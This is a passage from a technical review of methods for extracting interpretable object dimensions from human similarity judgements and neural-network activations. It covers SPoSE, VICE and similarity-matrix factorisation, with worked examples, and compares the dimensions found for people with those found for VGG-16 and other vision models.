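Choosing the best-matching dimension and reporting its correlation on the same objects also inflates that correlation. With 36 foods, the best of 16 unrelated dimensions would correlate at about 0.3 by chance. With 1,854 objects, the best of 50 would reach only about 0.05, so the inflation hardly affects the figures for THINGS.

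Split-half matching, which Mahner and colleagues used in their 2026 paper on factorising similarity matrices, avoids the inflation. They ran the factorisation 30 times and randomly divided the objects into two halves. For each pair of runs, they used one half to match the dimensions and the other to calculate the correlations between them. Dimensions that matched by chance on the first half would probably not agree on the second. They averaged the results over 100 random divisions and applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a correlation *r* into 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

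The corrected figure was above 0.82 for every dataset, including people's judgements, brain recordings and a neural network. A corrected figure of 0.82 corresponds to about 0.70 before the correction. The correction formula is meant for tests in which halving the number of questions makes each score less reliable. Using half of the objects makes the correlation between two columns less precise but not systematically lower, so the uncorrected figure is probably better to compare with SPoSE's threshold of 0.8.

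Researchers also have to choose one run to report. Mahner and colleagues take the run most similar to all the others. They advise against averaging the runs, because an average of several good tables may not be a good table. Muttenthaler and colleagues take the run with the median prediction error, which does not measure whether the run's columns are typical.

High agreement between runs shows that the optimiser reliably finds similar tables, but it cannot show that the axes are right, because the penalty pushes every run in the same direction. In the example with objects A and B, every run that kept the arrows' lengths would end at one of the same two tables, neither of which contains the original loadings. Low agreement is more informative. Mahner and colleagues warn that when a model has too many dimensions, the surplus ones may look meaningful although they only fit noise. A column that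 raters name easily but that disappears in the next run is probably one of these surplus dimensions.

### Other people, pictures and methods

Repeated runs use the same answers about the same photographs, so they can't show whether the dimensions would recur with other people. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect that they might not always recur, because a chef may group foods differently from other people and a linguist probably has a more complex understanding of adjectives. Comparing the 49 dimensions with the later 66 isn't an independent test either, because the 66 come from a larger collection that includes the earlier choices.

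A better test would split the participants in half and fit each half's choices separately. The full THINGS collection is big enough for this, since each half would have about two million choices, more than Zheng and colleagues used for the first fit. Dimensions that appeared in both halves would at least be common to two samples from the same population.

The dimensions that Schmidt and colleagues found for materials still appeared when almost a fifth of the materials were removed. When Stoinski and colleagues replaced photographs with words, the dimensions for colour and texture disappeared, but many semantic ones remained.

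The factorised similarity matrix of Mahner and colleagues predicted the similarities of the 48 test objects as well as SPoSE had. This does not prove that the two methods produce the same columns, because rotating a table leaves its similarities unchanged. Mahner and colleagues report that their dimensions match those from methods designed for a particular task, but they have only 35 columns to SPoSE's 66, so many of SPoSE's columns must be either merged or missing.

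### Why the number varies

The published fits differ in the amount of data, the assumptions about the loadings and the rule for keeping a dimension.

| Fit | Choices | Method | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2019 | 1.45 million | SPoSE | 49 |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2022 | About 1.5 million | SPoSE, average of 20 runs | 52 |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2022 | About 1.5 million | VICE, average of 20 runs | 44 |
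| Hebart and colleagues, 2023 | 4.7 million | SPoSE | 66 |
| Mahner and colleagues, 2024 | 4.7 million | VICE | 68 |
| Mahner and colleagues, 2026 | 4.7 million | Factorised similarity matrix | 35 |

More data reveals rarer properties. Suppose 20 of the 1,854 objects share a property that no other object has. The property can make two objects in a triplet more similar only if the triplet contains at least two of the 20. About one random triplet in 3,000 does, so the first SPoSE fit had about 430 such trials and the 2023 fit about 1,350. A column for this property stays in the table only if it improves the predictions for those trials by more than the penalty on its loadings. The penalty does not grow with the number of trials unless researchers raise λ, so a column whose penalty outweighed the improvement in the first fit can stay in the later one.

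The 2022 comparison used the same choices for both methods, so the difference between SPoSE's 52 dimensions and VICE's 44 must come from their different priors and rules for discarding columns. The starting number of columns does not seem to matter if it is large enough, since Muttenthaler and colleagues found that VICE then reduced the table to similar dimensions. On the larger collection, VICE kept slightly more dimensions than SPoSE, so neither method always gives the smaller number.

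Mahner and colleagues used a different standard for their fit with 35 dimensions. They chose the number of dimensions that best predicted similarities left out of the fit, using a procedure designed to avoid overestimating that number. Their 35 dimensions predicted 63.97 per cent of new choices and the 66 SPoSE dimensions predicted 64.12 per cent, a difference of about 15 choices in 10,000. The 35 dimensions cover 89.2 per cent of the range between chance and the noise ceiling, and the 66 cover 89.7 per cent.

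About 35 dimensions are enough to predict choices about random triplets, but describing every group of objects for which several million choices provide some evidence takes more than 60. The numbers of visual and semantic dimensions also depend on how finely the dimensions are divided, because splitting one colour dimension into three adds two visual dimensions without necessarily making colour more important. Comparisons between people and networks should therefore use the same method for both, and include how much each dimension contributes as well as how many there are.

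### A spectrum without a cut-off

Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, question whether there is a limited set of dimensions. They applied principal component analysis to the loadings of 720 objects on the 66 SPoSE dimensions. This method rotates the data to uncorrelated axes and sorts them by how much the objects vary along each. The resulting list of variances, called the spectrum, stays the same if the original loadings are rotated, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right axes.

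Gauthaman and Bonner found that the spectrum follows a power law across all 66 components, meaning that a component's variance is proportional to its rank raised to a negative power. With a power of −1, for example, the tenth component would have a tenth of the variance of the first. Such a curve has no natural stopping point, whereas one might expect a sharp drop after the last important dimension if people used a fixed number of them. They also found around a thousand reliable dimensions in brain responses to photographs of the same objects, a count limited by the number of measurement points in each brain region. They expect that a method without sparsity and non-negativity would extend the spectrum of people's judgements well beyond 66.

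That extension is so far a prediction. The analysis used the fitted SPoSE table rather than the choices themselves, and a table with 66 columns cannot have more than 66 components. The penalty and the removal of small columns also shaped the spectrum. To find out how much, one could simulate choices from a table with a known number of equally important dimensions, fit SPoSE to those choices and check whether a power law still appears.

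Even if the power law does continue, a few dozen dimensions could still predict people's choices almost as well as possible. A component's contribution to the variation in similarity depends on the square of its variance, because similarity multiplies the loadings of two objects. A component with a tenth of the variance of the first therefore contributes only a hundredth as much to the differences in similarity. Suppose the variances followed a power of −1 for 1,000 components:

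| Components kept | Share of the variance in loadings | Share of the variance in similarities |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 55% | 98% |
| 66 | 64% | 99% |

A model with 35 components would miss almost half of the variation between objects but still reproduce nearly all of the variation in their similarities. Small models can therefore do well on random triplets even if there is a long tail of minor dimensions. The power law is evidence against these models only if someone presents their dimensions as a complete list of what people know about objects.

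The tail would matter most for objects that share all their major properties. Three breeds of dog have nearly the same loadings on dimensions such as being an animal or being fluffy, so a choice among them has to depend on something else. Either a long tail or a finite list of perhaps 80 dimensions would explain why the count grew from 49 to 66 with no gain in accuracy. To distinguish the two, researchers would need many more triplets from within single categories, and would have to count only new dimensions that recur in separate groups of participants.

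## Extracting dimensions from a network's activations

When a neural network processes a photograph, each unit produces a number called its activation, and the activations in one layer together describe the photograph. A layer can have thousands of units (4,096 in the next-to-last layer of VGG-16), and a single unit need not correspond to any nameable property. Two procedures reduce the activations to a few dozen nameable dimensions. Sampling uses the activations to calculate odd-one-out choices and fits them with SPoSE or VICE, as if the network were a participant. Because these choices are calculated rather than collected, researchers can have as many triplets as they need. Factorisation calculates the similarity of every pair of photographs and splits the resulting table directly into dimensions.

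### Sampling choices from a network

Mahner and colleagues used sampling in their comparison of people with VGG-16. They measured the similarity of two photographs by the dot product of their activations, the same sum of products that SPoSE calculates from loadings. The pair with the highest dot product stays together, and the remaining photograph is the odd one out. Here is an invented layer with three units:

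| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cherry | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The dot product is 12 for the strawberry and the fire engine and 8 for each other pair, so the cherry is the odd one out. If unit 1 responds to red, this network has grouped the objects by colour, whereas most people would probably group them by kind.

The researchers used 24,102 photographs, which form about 2.3 trillion triplets. They drew 20 million of these at random, which is fewer than one in 100,000 but enough for each photograph to appear in about 2,500. They then fitted VICE, as they had for the human choices. Even with so small a sample, the resulting few dozen dimensions reproduced 84 per cent of the variance in the network's own similarities.

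The main advantage of sampling is that the same method is used to fit dimensions to human and network choices, so the method can't explain a difference between their dimensions. However, people disagree more often when a decision is close, and the fit uses this to estimate degrees of similarity. A network always gives the same answer for the same three photographs, however small the margin, so the fit has to infer the degrees from how often a pair wins against different third photographs.

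A network also processes the whole photograph, whereas participants were told to focus on the object. To test whether this matters, Mahner and colleagues gave 300 triplets to two groups of people, telling one to focus on the object and the other on the entire image, and collected about 80 answers per triplet from each group. The two groups' choices agreed at 0.872, almost equal to the limit of 0.874 set by disagreement within the object group. The instruction is therefore unlikely to explain differences between people and networks.

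Sampling gives loadings only for photographs in the triplets. For new photographs, the researchers used a regression to predict the loadings from the network's activations, much as DimPred does for human dimensions. The regression explained over 75 per cent of the variance in every VGG-16 dimension.

### Factorising the similarity matrix

Calculating all the similarities and then keeping only the winner of each triplet discards information. Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF), which Mahner and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper on factorising similarity matrices, uses the similarities themselves. It looks for a non-negative table of loadings *W* whose sums of products come as close as possible to the known similarities *S*:

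$$\min_{W \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\Bigl(S_{ij} - \sum_{f=1}^{r} w_{if}\,w_{jf}\Bigr)^2$$

Here *r* is the number of dimensions, and the mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the similarity of *i* and *j* is known and 0 if it is missing, so missing pairs add nothing to the error. Without the mask, this is ordinary symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation. SRF has no penalty on large loadings, so any sparsity comes from the data and from non-negativity. The objective does include each item's similarity to itself, which odd-one-out choices don't provide, and this limits the overall size of the item's loadings.

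The program fits the loadings by keeping a complete working copy of the matrix and alternating between two steps. It first adjusts the loadings to match the copy. It then updates the copy, replacing each missing cell with the loadings' current prediction. Each known cell becomes a weighted average, one quarter the measured similarity and three quarters the prediction, with a correction for any mismatch left over from earlier rounds. The program repeats these steps until the loadings' predictions match the copy.

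Filling the gaps once before fitting, for example with the median similarity, is simpler, but in simulations it recovered the true dimensions less well than leaving them empty. If a dog and a wolf never appeared together, a middling value for that pair would count as evidence that they have little in common.

Like SPoSE, SRF can reach different solutions from different random starts, and the columns come out in a different order each time. The researchers match the columns of two runs one to one, choosing the assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose one run has columns A1 and A2, and another has B1 and B2. A1 has a similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Matching each column in the first run to its most similar column in the second would use B1 twice. Pairing A1 with B1 first would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. The best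 assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which totals 1.65. The researchers can tell which run is the most typical only after matching the columns.

### From triplet counts to similarities

SRF can also analyse people's choices, once researchers have turned them into a similarity matrix. If a pair appeared in *m* triplets and people kept it together in *c* of them, its similarity is

$$s = \frac{c+1}{m+2}$$

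A pair that people kept together in six of eight triplets gets 7/10, or 0.70. The added constants prevent extreme values when there is little evidence, so a pair that appeared once and stayed together gets 2/3 instead of 1. They also pull rarely shown pairs towards one half. Because a pair stays together only a third of the time by chance, this slightly overstates the similarity of those pairs. SRF treats a pair that never appeared as missing.

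On the THINGS choices, SRF's 35 dimensions predicted new answers almost as well as SPoSE's 66. SRF does not use the identity of the third object shown with a pair, because its counts pool all the triplets in which the pair appeared. The small loss in accuracy suggests that the counts contain nearly all the information in the choices that is useful to a model that adds up shared properties.

### Why hidden similarities are easy to predict

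One form of cross-validation is to choose the number of dimensions that best predicts similarities left out of the fit. Ordinary cross-validation works poorly here because the similarities used in the fit can already imply the ones left out.

Suppose the similarity of two objects is the product of their loadings on a single dimension, and objects A, B and C have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A's similarity is 1 to itself, 0.8 to B and 0.5 to C. The hidden similarity of B and C can be calculated from these three numbers as 0.8 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.4. A model with too many dimensions can also find this value, so testing it on the hidden similarity doesn't rule that model out.

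The same holds for any number of dimensions. If the matrix has exactly *r* dimensions, the similarities of *r* reference objects to themselves, to each other and to everything else normally determine all the others. For 1,854 objects and 35 dimensions, that is about 64,000 pairs, less than 4 per cent of the total. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation fits the model to 80 per cent of the pairs at a time and tests it on the rest. Without noise, the error on the hidden pairs falls to zero at the correct number of dimensions and stays there for every larger number. Mahner and colleagues warn that, with noise, larger models may still get credit for matching hidden values that the training data imply, which biases the choice towards too many dimensions.

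SRF therefore sets part of the matrix aside before cross-validation. It first finds the smallest random share of pairs that preserves at least 90 per cent of the matrix's main structure, measured by its leading eigenvalues. For the THINGS choices, this share is 65 per cent. SRF then keeps 81 per cent of the pairs and divides them into five folds, so that each fit trains on 65 per cent of all pairs and predicts another 16 per cent. The remaining 19 per cent are left out of cross-validation. After five repetitions, SRF selects the number of dimensions with the lowest average error and uses all the data for the final fit.

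Mahner and colleagues intend this restriction to keep the training pairs below the number at which randomly scattered entries determine the rest. Theory gives that number only up to an unknown constant, and 65 per cent of the THINGS pairs is still about 17 times the minimum of 64,000 pairs. The restriction may therefore reduce the problem without removing it. The procedure's performance when the correct answer is known is a better argument for using it.

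### Tests on simulated and real data

For these tests, the researchers generated loadings at random, calculated the similarities and added noise. SRF recovered the original dimensions accurately when each object had a high loading on only a few of them, and less accurately when every object had some loading on all of them. Moderate noise reduced accuracy only slightly. SRF's cross-validation estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis. The scree test is based on the point where the matrix's eigenvalues level off, while parallel analysis keeps the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than those of random data. All the simulated matrices had the structure that SRF assumes, which a network's similarities may not have.

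On real data, the number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 268:

| Source of the similarities | Items | Dimensions | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People arranging pictures by similarity | 92 | 2 | 67% |
| People rating pairs of animal pictures | 120 | 10 | 90% |
| People rating pairs of varied pictures | 120 | 6 | 86% |
| People's odd-one-out choices (THINGS) | 1,854 | 35 | 61% |
| CLIP | 1,854 | 40 | 88% |
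| Recordings from a macaque visual area | 1,854 | 78 | 98% |
| One person's brain scans | 9,841 | 78 | 99% |
| Word associations | 8,647 | 268 | n/a |

These numbers depend on the items, the task and the noise in the data, so they don't measure how rich each system's representation is. People produced 2, 6, 10 and 35 dimensions with different items and tasks. With only 92 pictures, the analysis found little more than the division between animate and inanimate things. Noise limits the number because cross-validation can't support a dimension that it can't distinguish from error, and each THINGS similarity rests on only a few answers. So CLIP's 40 dimensions aren't evidence that it distinguishes more properties than people do.

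The word associations show how SRF performs on very incomplete data, since only 1.27 per cent of the word pairs had a positive association. The 268 dimensions still predicted separate ratings of the words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for how pleasant a word's meaning is.

SRF's advantage over the usual method, correlating a property with the whole matrix, was largest in the most realistic simulations, which drew 50 objects and five SPoSE dimensions 1,000 times. It was smaller with artificial, unrelated categories. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched each object's SRF dimensions to the true ones using only the other objects. Correlation with the whole matrix often missed minor dimensions such as "fluffy" or "orange", so a researcher who uses it to test whether a network represents softness could get a false negative.

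### Choosing the layer

The properties that appear depend on which layer the dimensions come from. Researchers usually choose the next-to-last layer because it holds the last description of the image before the network's output. Mahner and colleagues also extracted dimensions from early, middle and late convolutional layers of VGG-16, which detect visual patterns at each position in the image. The next-to-last layer's similarities were closest to people's, and it had the highest ratio of semantic to visual dimensions. Visual dimensions dominated most strongly in the early layers.

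This comparison may understate what the convolutional layers represent, because the researchers averaged each pattern's activation over all positions, which discards the arrangement of the parts. Choosing the layer that best matches people makes any remaining difference more convincing, but the results then describe only that layer, not the whole network.

### Dot products, radial kernels and bandwidth

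The dot product suits activations that can't be negative, such as those of VGG-16 after its final step sets negative values to zero. It depends on the overall strength of the activations as well as their pattern, so doubling all the activations for one photograph doubles its similarity to every other photograph. In the example with three units, the fire engine is paired with the strawberry partly because its activations are large.

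Many networks have negative activations, which can produce negative dot products that no table of non-negative loadings can reproduce. SRF then uses a radial kernel, which turns the distance $d_{ij}$ between two photographs' activations into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the example, the strawberry is 1.4 from the cherry and 2.4 from the fire engine, so the radial kernel makes the fire engine the odd one out. It therefore groups the objects by kind, whereas the other measure groups them by colour from the same activations. A comparison between networks should use one measure throughout. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used the radial kernel for all 162 networks.

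The kernel has a constant to set, the bandwidth σ, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Researchers express it as a multiple of the median distance between photographs:

| Distance between two photographs | σ = 0.1 × median | σ = 0.4 × median | σ = 1.0 × median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | Almost 0 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| The median | Almost 0 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 times the median | Almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.32 |

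If the bandwidth is very small, almost every photograph resembles only itself, and a few dozen dimensions can explain little of the similarity matrix. If it is very large, all similarities approach 1. A single column with equal loadings then explains most of the matrix, but the remaining differences are too small to determine the other columns, which vary between runs. In the study of 162 networks, the variance explained rose with the bandwidth while agreement between runs fell. Mahner and colleagues tried eight bandwidths for each network and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of variance explained and agreement, which is low if either value is low. The best bandwidth was consistently about 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance, and the SRF paper uses 0.4.

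This criterion favours dimensions that are easy to recover, which aren't necessarily the most important ones in the network. At 0.4, half of all pairs have a similarity below 0.05, so the result depends mostly on groups of close neighbours. A broad property that many otherwise different photographs share, such as being man-made, could split into several narrower dimensions.

### How many photographs and dimensions

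People in the THINGS task saw one photograph per object, but networks can process many more. The VGG-16 study used 13 per object and the study of 162 networks used 12. More photographs give more precise estimates and help to distinguish properties of the object from those of a particular photograph. For example, every photograph of a car should have a high loading on a vehicle dimension, but only photographs of red cars should have a high loading on a redness dimension.

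One drawback is that the human and network data then come from different sets of images, so a direct comparison must use the 1,854 photographs that people saw. The matrix also grows with the square of the number of photographs, and 22,248 photographs produce about 247 million pairs.

Cross-validation can choose the number of dimensions for a single network, but a fixed number is more practical for comparing many networks, because a network with 80 dimensions would divide properties more finely than one with 20. The study of 162 networks used 50 dimensions and ranked the networks by how widely other networks shared their dimensions. Repeating the analysis with 10, 30, 100 and 200 dimensions gave rankings that correlated at 0.93 or more with the original, except at 200. The exact number therefore matters little for such rankings, though it can still change what an individual dimension means.

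The SRF paper also offers a mathematical argument that small mistakes are tolerable. Under several simplifying assumptions, fitting *r* dimensions when the correct number is *r*\* causes a relative squared error in the loadings of at least

$$\Bigl(1 - (r/r^*)^{1/4}\Bigr)^2$$

The smallest possible error under the formula is only 0.3 per cent for 50 dimensions instead of 40, and 3.6 per cent for 80 instead of 40. The actual error could be much larger, so the repeated analyses are better evidence of tolerance.

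### What the similarities leave out

A similarity matrix reflects only the differences among the photographs in the set. If two photographs differ by 3 in one unit's activation and by 0.1 in another's, the first unit adds 9 to their squared distance and the second adds 0.01. If the second unit varies this little across the whole set, it will hardly influence any dimension, even if later layers give it a large weight. THINGS photographs mostly show one object in the centre, so features for crowded scenes or for the number of objects could easily go unnoticed without a more varied set of images.

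The model also treats all dimensions as separate columns on one level. Networks may instead organise concepts in a hierarchy, with broad distinctions such as animals versus objects at the top and breeds of dog further down. SRF could produce a column for animals and another for dogs, but it cannot represent that one contains the other, and it may divide their shared similarity between the columns arbitrarily. It also misses similarity that depends on a combination of properties, as when two objects count as alike only if both are red and edible.

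Another problem is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. This is possible if each feature corresponds to a pattern across many units and only a few features are active at once. The patterns must overlap, so two photographs can have partly similar activations without sharing a feature. Fifty dimensions cannot separate thousands of features, and a dimension that raters find meaningless might be a mixture of several meaningful features.

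Sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for finding features in networks, decompose the activations instead of the similarities. They learn a set of directions, often thousands, and describe each input by the few that are active, which makes them better suited to features in superposition. Comparing many networks this way requires matching all these features across different activation spaces, whereas SRF describes each network by a few dimensions with loadings on the same photographs.

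## Comparing human dimensions with those of the VGG-16 vision network

Object similarities calculated from VGG-16's activations have a correlation of 0.55 with human similarities. Mahner and colleagues asked which properties account for the agreement and which for the disagreement. Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025, treats the network as one more participant in the odd-one-out task. VICE produced 68 dimensions from the 4.7 million human choices in THINGS and 70 from the 20 million choices sampled from the network's next-to-last layer.

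The human dimensions account for 82.85 per cent of the variance in people's similarities, which is 91.20 per cent of what any model could explain given the noise in their answers. The network's 70 dimensions account for 84 per cent of the variance in its similarities. Its choices contain no noise, so the remaining 16 per cent is structure that the dimensions do not capture. Both sets fit well enough that poor fit could not explain a large difference between them.

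The researchers ran VICE from 32 random starts to avoid reporting an unusual fit. They compared the runs by split-half matching and kept the one with the highest average correlation. Before averaging, they applied Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1, so correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.77 instead of 0.70.

### An old network and four newer ones

VGG-16 dates from 2014 and learned its classes from ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs of animals, everyday objects and scenes. Mahner and colleagues chose it because cognitive neuroscientists have used it widely. Earlier studies had found that it corresponds fairly well to human behaviour and brain activity, and that it predicts similarity judgements well. Any differences between VGG-16 and humans would therefore not come from choosing a network already known to be a bad model of people.

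The network's age may also matter less than one would expect. *Human alignment of neural network representations* compared many networks with three sets of human similarity judgements and found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on the match. The training data and the training task mattered much more. A useful check on VGG-16 should therefore include networks that learned from other data or for another purpose, and two of the four that Mahner and colleagues added do so:

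| Network | Training task | Differs from VGG-16 in |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes | Architecture |
| DenseNet | Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes | Architecture |
| Barlow Twins (a ResNet50) | Describing two altered versions of a photograph alike, without labels | Architecture and task |
| CLIP | Matching photographs with captions | Architecture, task and data |

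The two ResNet50 networks share an architecture and a set of training photographs, so a difference between them would reflect the training task. CLIP differs from both in architecture, training data and training task, so a difference between it and them couldn't be attributed to any one of these. The newest of the five networks date from 2021, so the study provides little evidence about the latest vision systems.

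### Visual, semantic and mixed dimensions

Two experts looked at the photographs with the highest loadings on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture of both, or unclear. They rated the dimensions of people and of all five networks without knowing the source of each. They agreed 81.86 per cent of the time, and a third rater settled the other cases. Random answers spread evenly over the four categories would have matched 25 per cent of the time, so the distinction was fairly clear to both raters.

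Many of VGG-16's dimensions resemble human ones. Those classed as semantic include food, technology and home, the visual ones include round, green and stringy, and "green and organic" is classed as mixed. The researchers count softness as semantic because it is something we know about an object, although it is also visible in a photograph of a fluffy blanket. Decisions like this affect the number of dimensions in each category.

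The network also has dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped things, although other research suggests that networks classify images by texture more than by shape. Mahner and colleagues conclude that networks learn basic shapes, even if this may not show in how they classify images.

In the overall classification, semantic dimensions clearly dominate for people, with only a few mixed ones, while visual and mixed dimensions dominate for VGG-16. The paper shows these shares as bars and gives exact figures only for the unclear dimensions, which make up five of the 68 human dimensions (7.35 per cent) and six of the network's 70 (8.57 per cent). These are too few and too similar in number to explain the difference between people and the network. The network's dimensions were also less interpretable overall.

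The other four networks also had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did, so the visual bias is not specific to VGG-16's architecture. It also doesn't require training on class labels, since Barlow Twins is trained without them.

More surprisingly, CLIP also had a visual bias, though a smaller one than VGG-16. CLIP was trained on captions, which describe what things are and what is happening to them, so one might expect it to group photographs by meaning. Mahner and colleagues infer that training for classification cannot be the whole cause of the bias. They suggest that training on text and images together, or on larger and more varied data, might reduce it. CLIP differs from VGG-16 in both respects, so comparing the two is not enough to tell which one helps. CLIP also predicts activity in the human visual cortex better than VGG-16 does, and the researchers suggest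 that better models of high-level vision may have a larger share of semantic dimensions in general. Establishing this would require testing many more networks.

Still, classification training probably doesn't help. A network trained to name 1,000 classes is penalised equally for mistaking a spaniel for a lorry and for mistaking it for a terrier, provided it gives the correct class the same probability. Nothing in the task directly rewards it for representing which classes belong together. Because vision systems can organise images differently from people, one that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car may fail to capture that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal (Google DeepMind, 2025).

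Purely semantic dimensions are less prominent in VGG-16 than in people, and many of the network's other dimensions combine appearance with meaning. For example, a dimension for green, organic things groups plants together, so it carries some meaning as well as a colour. In their later survey of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues describe the dimensions in this study as dominated by visual rather than semantic properties, but the mixed dimensions make that summary less accurate.

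The next-to-last layer of VGG-16 has the highest ratio of semantic to visual dimensions among the layers the researchers tested, but its share of semantic dimensions is still lower than in people.

### Heat maps, generated images and edited photographs

A VGG-16 dimension can resemble a human one in its top photographs but depend on different image features. The researchers therefore ran three kinds of experiment on images to test what drives VGG-16's dimensions. All three use the regression that predicts loadings for new photographs. This regression explained over 85 per cent of the variance in most dimensions.

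To make the heat maps, Mahner and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the predicted loading on a dimension. Grad-CAM is a common method for finding which parts of a picture influence a network's output. It calculates how much the output would change if the activations for each part of the picture changed slightly, and colours the most influential parts. Researchers usually apply it to a class, for example to learn which part of a picture makes a network classify it as a dog. If the dimension name "fire-related" is right, the map for a burning torch should highlight the flame and not the handle. In the published examples, the highlighted regions fit the names, and different dimensions depended on different parts of the same photograph.

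The researchers also generated new images to produce the highest possible loading on a dimension. StyleGAN-XL, a network that turns lists of random numbers into realistic pictures, first made 100,000 images, and the regression predicted each image's loadings. Starting from the highest-scoring images for a dimension, the researchers adjusted the underlying numbers in small steps to raise the loading further. This technique normally targets a single unit or a small group of units, but here it targeted a pattern across the whole layer. The resulting pictures again fitted the names people had given the dimensions.

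In the third experiment, the researchers edited the colours, shapes and backgrounds of photographs, which can separate properties that usually occur together, such as an object's colour and its shape. When they predicted the loadings again, those on the relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected.

These experiments would normally count as good evidence that the dimensions are named accurately. Hebart recalls in *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2025) that the team at first thought the network's dimensions looked very similar to those of people. They changed their minds when they compared the two sets photograph by photograph.

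### Matching the dimensions one to one

For each human dimension, Mahner and colleagues found the network dimension that correlated most strongly with it across the photographs. They did this both with and without allowing several human dimensions to share the same network dimension. The best few pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the remaining pairs.

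The overall agreement is spread across many dimensions, though some contribute more than others. To test whether a handful of good matches could account for all of it, the researchers added network dimensions one at a time and measured how much of the variance in the human similarity matrix they explained. It took 40 of the 70 dimensions to reach 95 per cent of the explained variance, whereas it would have taken 67 if all had contributed equally. The 95 per cent is a share of a modest total, since the two matrices have only about 30 per cent of their variance in common.

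The researchers then examined pairs of closely matched human and network dimensions. For each pair, they selected photographs with high loadings on both dimensions, only on the human one, or only on the network's. The photographs with high loadings on both fit the dimensions' names. For the animal dimensions, the photographs with high loadings only on the human one also showed animals, although their loadings on the network's were very low. Those with high loadings only on the network's included natural objects, cages and mesh. Similarly, the human string dimension covered string-like things, while the network's also covered objects that may share a thin, curved outline or some other image feature.

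Some mismatches are inevitable when two dimensions correlate at 0.80 or less, and the researchers deliberately looked for the largest. But the photographs that scored highly only for the network are not the random assortment we would expect if its dimension were simply a noisy version of the human one. They include cages and mesh, which look alike, so the dimension probably depends partly on a visual pattern. Perhaps many animals in the training photographs stood behind bars, or the network responds similarly to mesh and to scales or fur. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

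An invented example makes it easier to see how such a dimension could pass all three image experiments. Suppose its loading is 1 for a furry animal plus 0.6 for a mesh pattern:

| Photograph | Furry animal | Mesh | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger in a cage | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Empty cage | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Snail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The snail has no loading on this dimension and the empty cage has a fairly high one, but the evidence would still fit the name "animal". The top photographs would all show animals, so raters would write "animal". A heat map of the rabbit photograph would highlight the rabbit, and erasing the rabbit would lower the loading to zero. A generated image would show something furry, perhaps behind bars.

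The experiments start with an already named property, or with the highest-scoring images, and confirm that this property raises the loading. They are much less suited to finding animals that the dimension misses, or other things that raise the loading. Comparison with the human dimension exposes both kinds of error because it has a loading for each of the 1,854 objects. Mahner told the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences that the mismatch was "something we would have missed with standard techniques".

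Human loadings are a reasonable standard for judging whether the network has a human-like animal dimension, but they are less suitable for judging whether the network's dimension is coherent. The dimension might track one visual property very consistently even if there is no common word for that property.

### Which dimensions decide a choice

The number of visual dimensions says little about their importance, because a dimension with small loadings may rarely affect a choice. Mahner and colleagues therefore measured how much each dimension contributes to individual choices. They took a triplet, removed one dimension from the table of loadings, calculated the choice probabilities again and recorded the change. They then put the dimension back and removed the next one. If $p$ is the original probability of a choice and $p_{-f}$ its probability without dimension *f*, the relevance of the dimension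 is

$$r_f = p - p_{-f}$$

A positive value means that the dimension supported the choice, and a negative value that it favoured another answer. In the earlier example with a lion, a beetle and a coin, the coin was the likely odd one out, with a probability of 0.69. Removing each of the three dimensions in turn gives:

| Dimension removed | Similarity of lion and beetle | Similarity of beetle and coin | Probability of picking the coin | Relevance |
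|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 0.75 | 0.686 | n/a |
| Animal | 0 | 0.75 | 0.243 | 0.443 |
| Metallic | 1.92 | 0.60 | 0.707 | −0.021 |
| Round | 1.92 | 0.15 | 0.759 | −0.073 |

Without the animal dimension, the probability that the coin is the odd one out falls to 0.24, and the lion becomes the most likely choice because the beetle and the coin still share some roundness and shine. Removing either the roundness or the shine dimension instead makes the coin slightly more likely to be chosen, since both had made it more similar to the beetle.

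The researchers calculated these scores for 10 million random triplets and recorded the most relevant dimension in each. This was most often a semantic dimension for people, while visual and mixed dimensions were more relevant for VGG-16. The difference was larger than the difference in how many dimensions of each type they had, so semantic dimensions influence people's choices even more than their number suggests. Visual dimensions still decided some human choices.

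Recording only the top dimension makes the result depend somewhat on how finely a fit divides its properties. Suppose the animal dimension were split into two equal columns. Removing one would lower the coin's probability only to 0.46, so each column would have a relevance of 0.23 instead of 0.44, and a visual dimension with a relevance of 0.30 would rank first. If people's semantic properties are divided more finely than the network's, the published count therefore understates their influence, and the true contrast between people and the network is larger. Adding up the relevance of all semantic dimensions in each triplet would reduce this problem.

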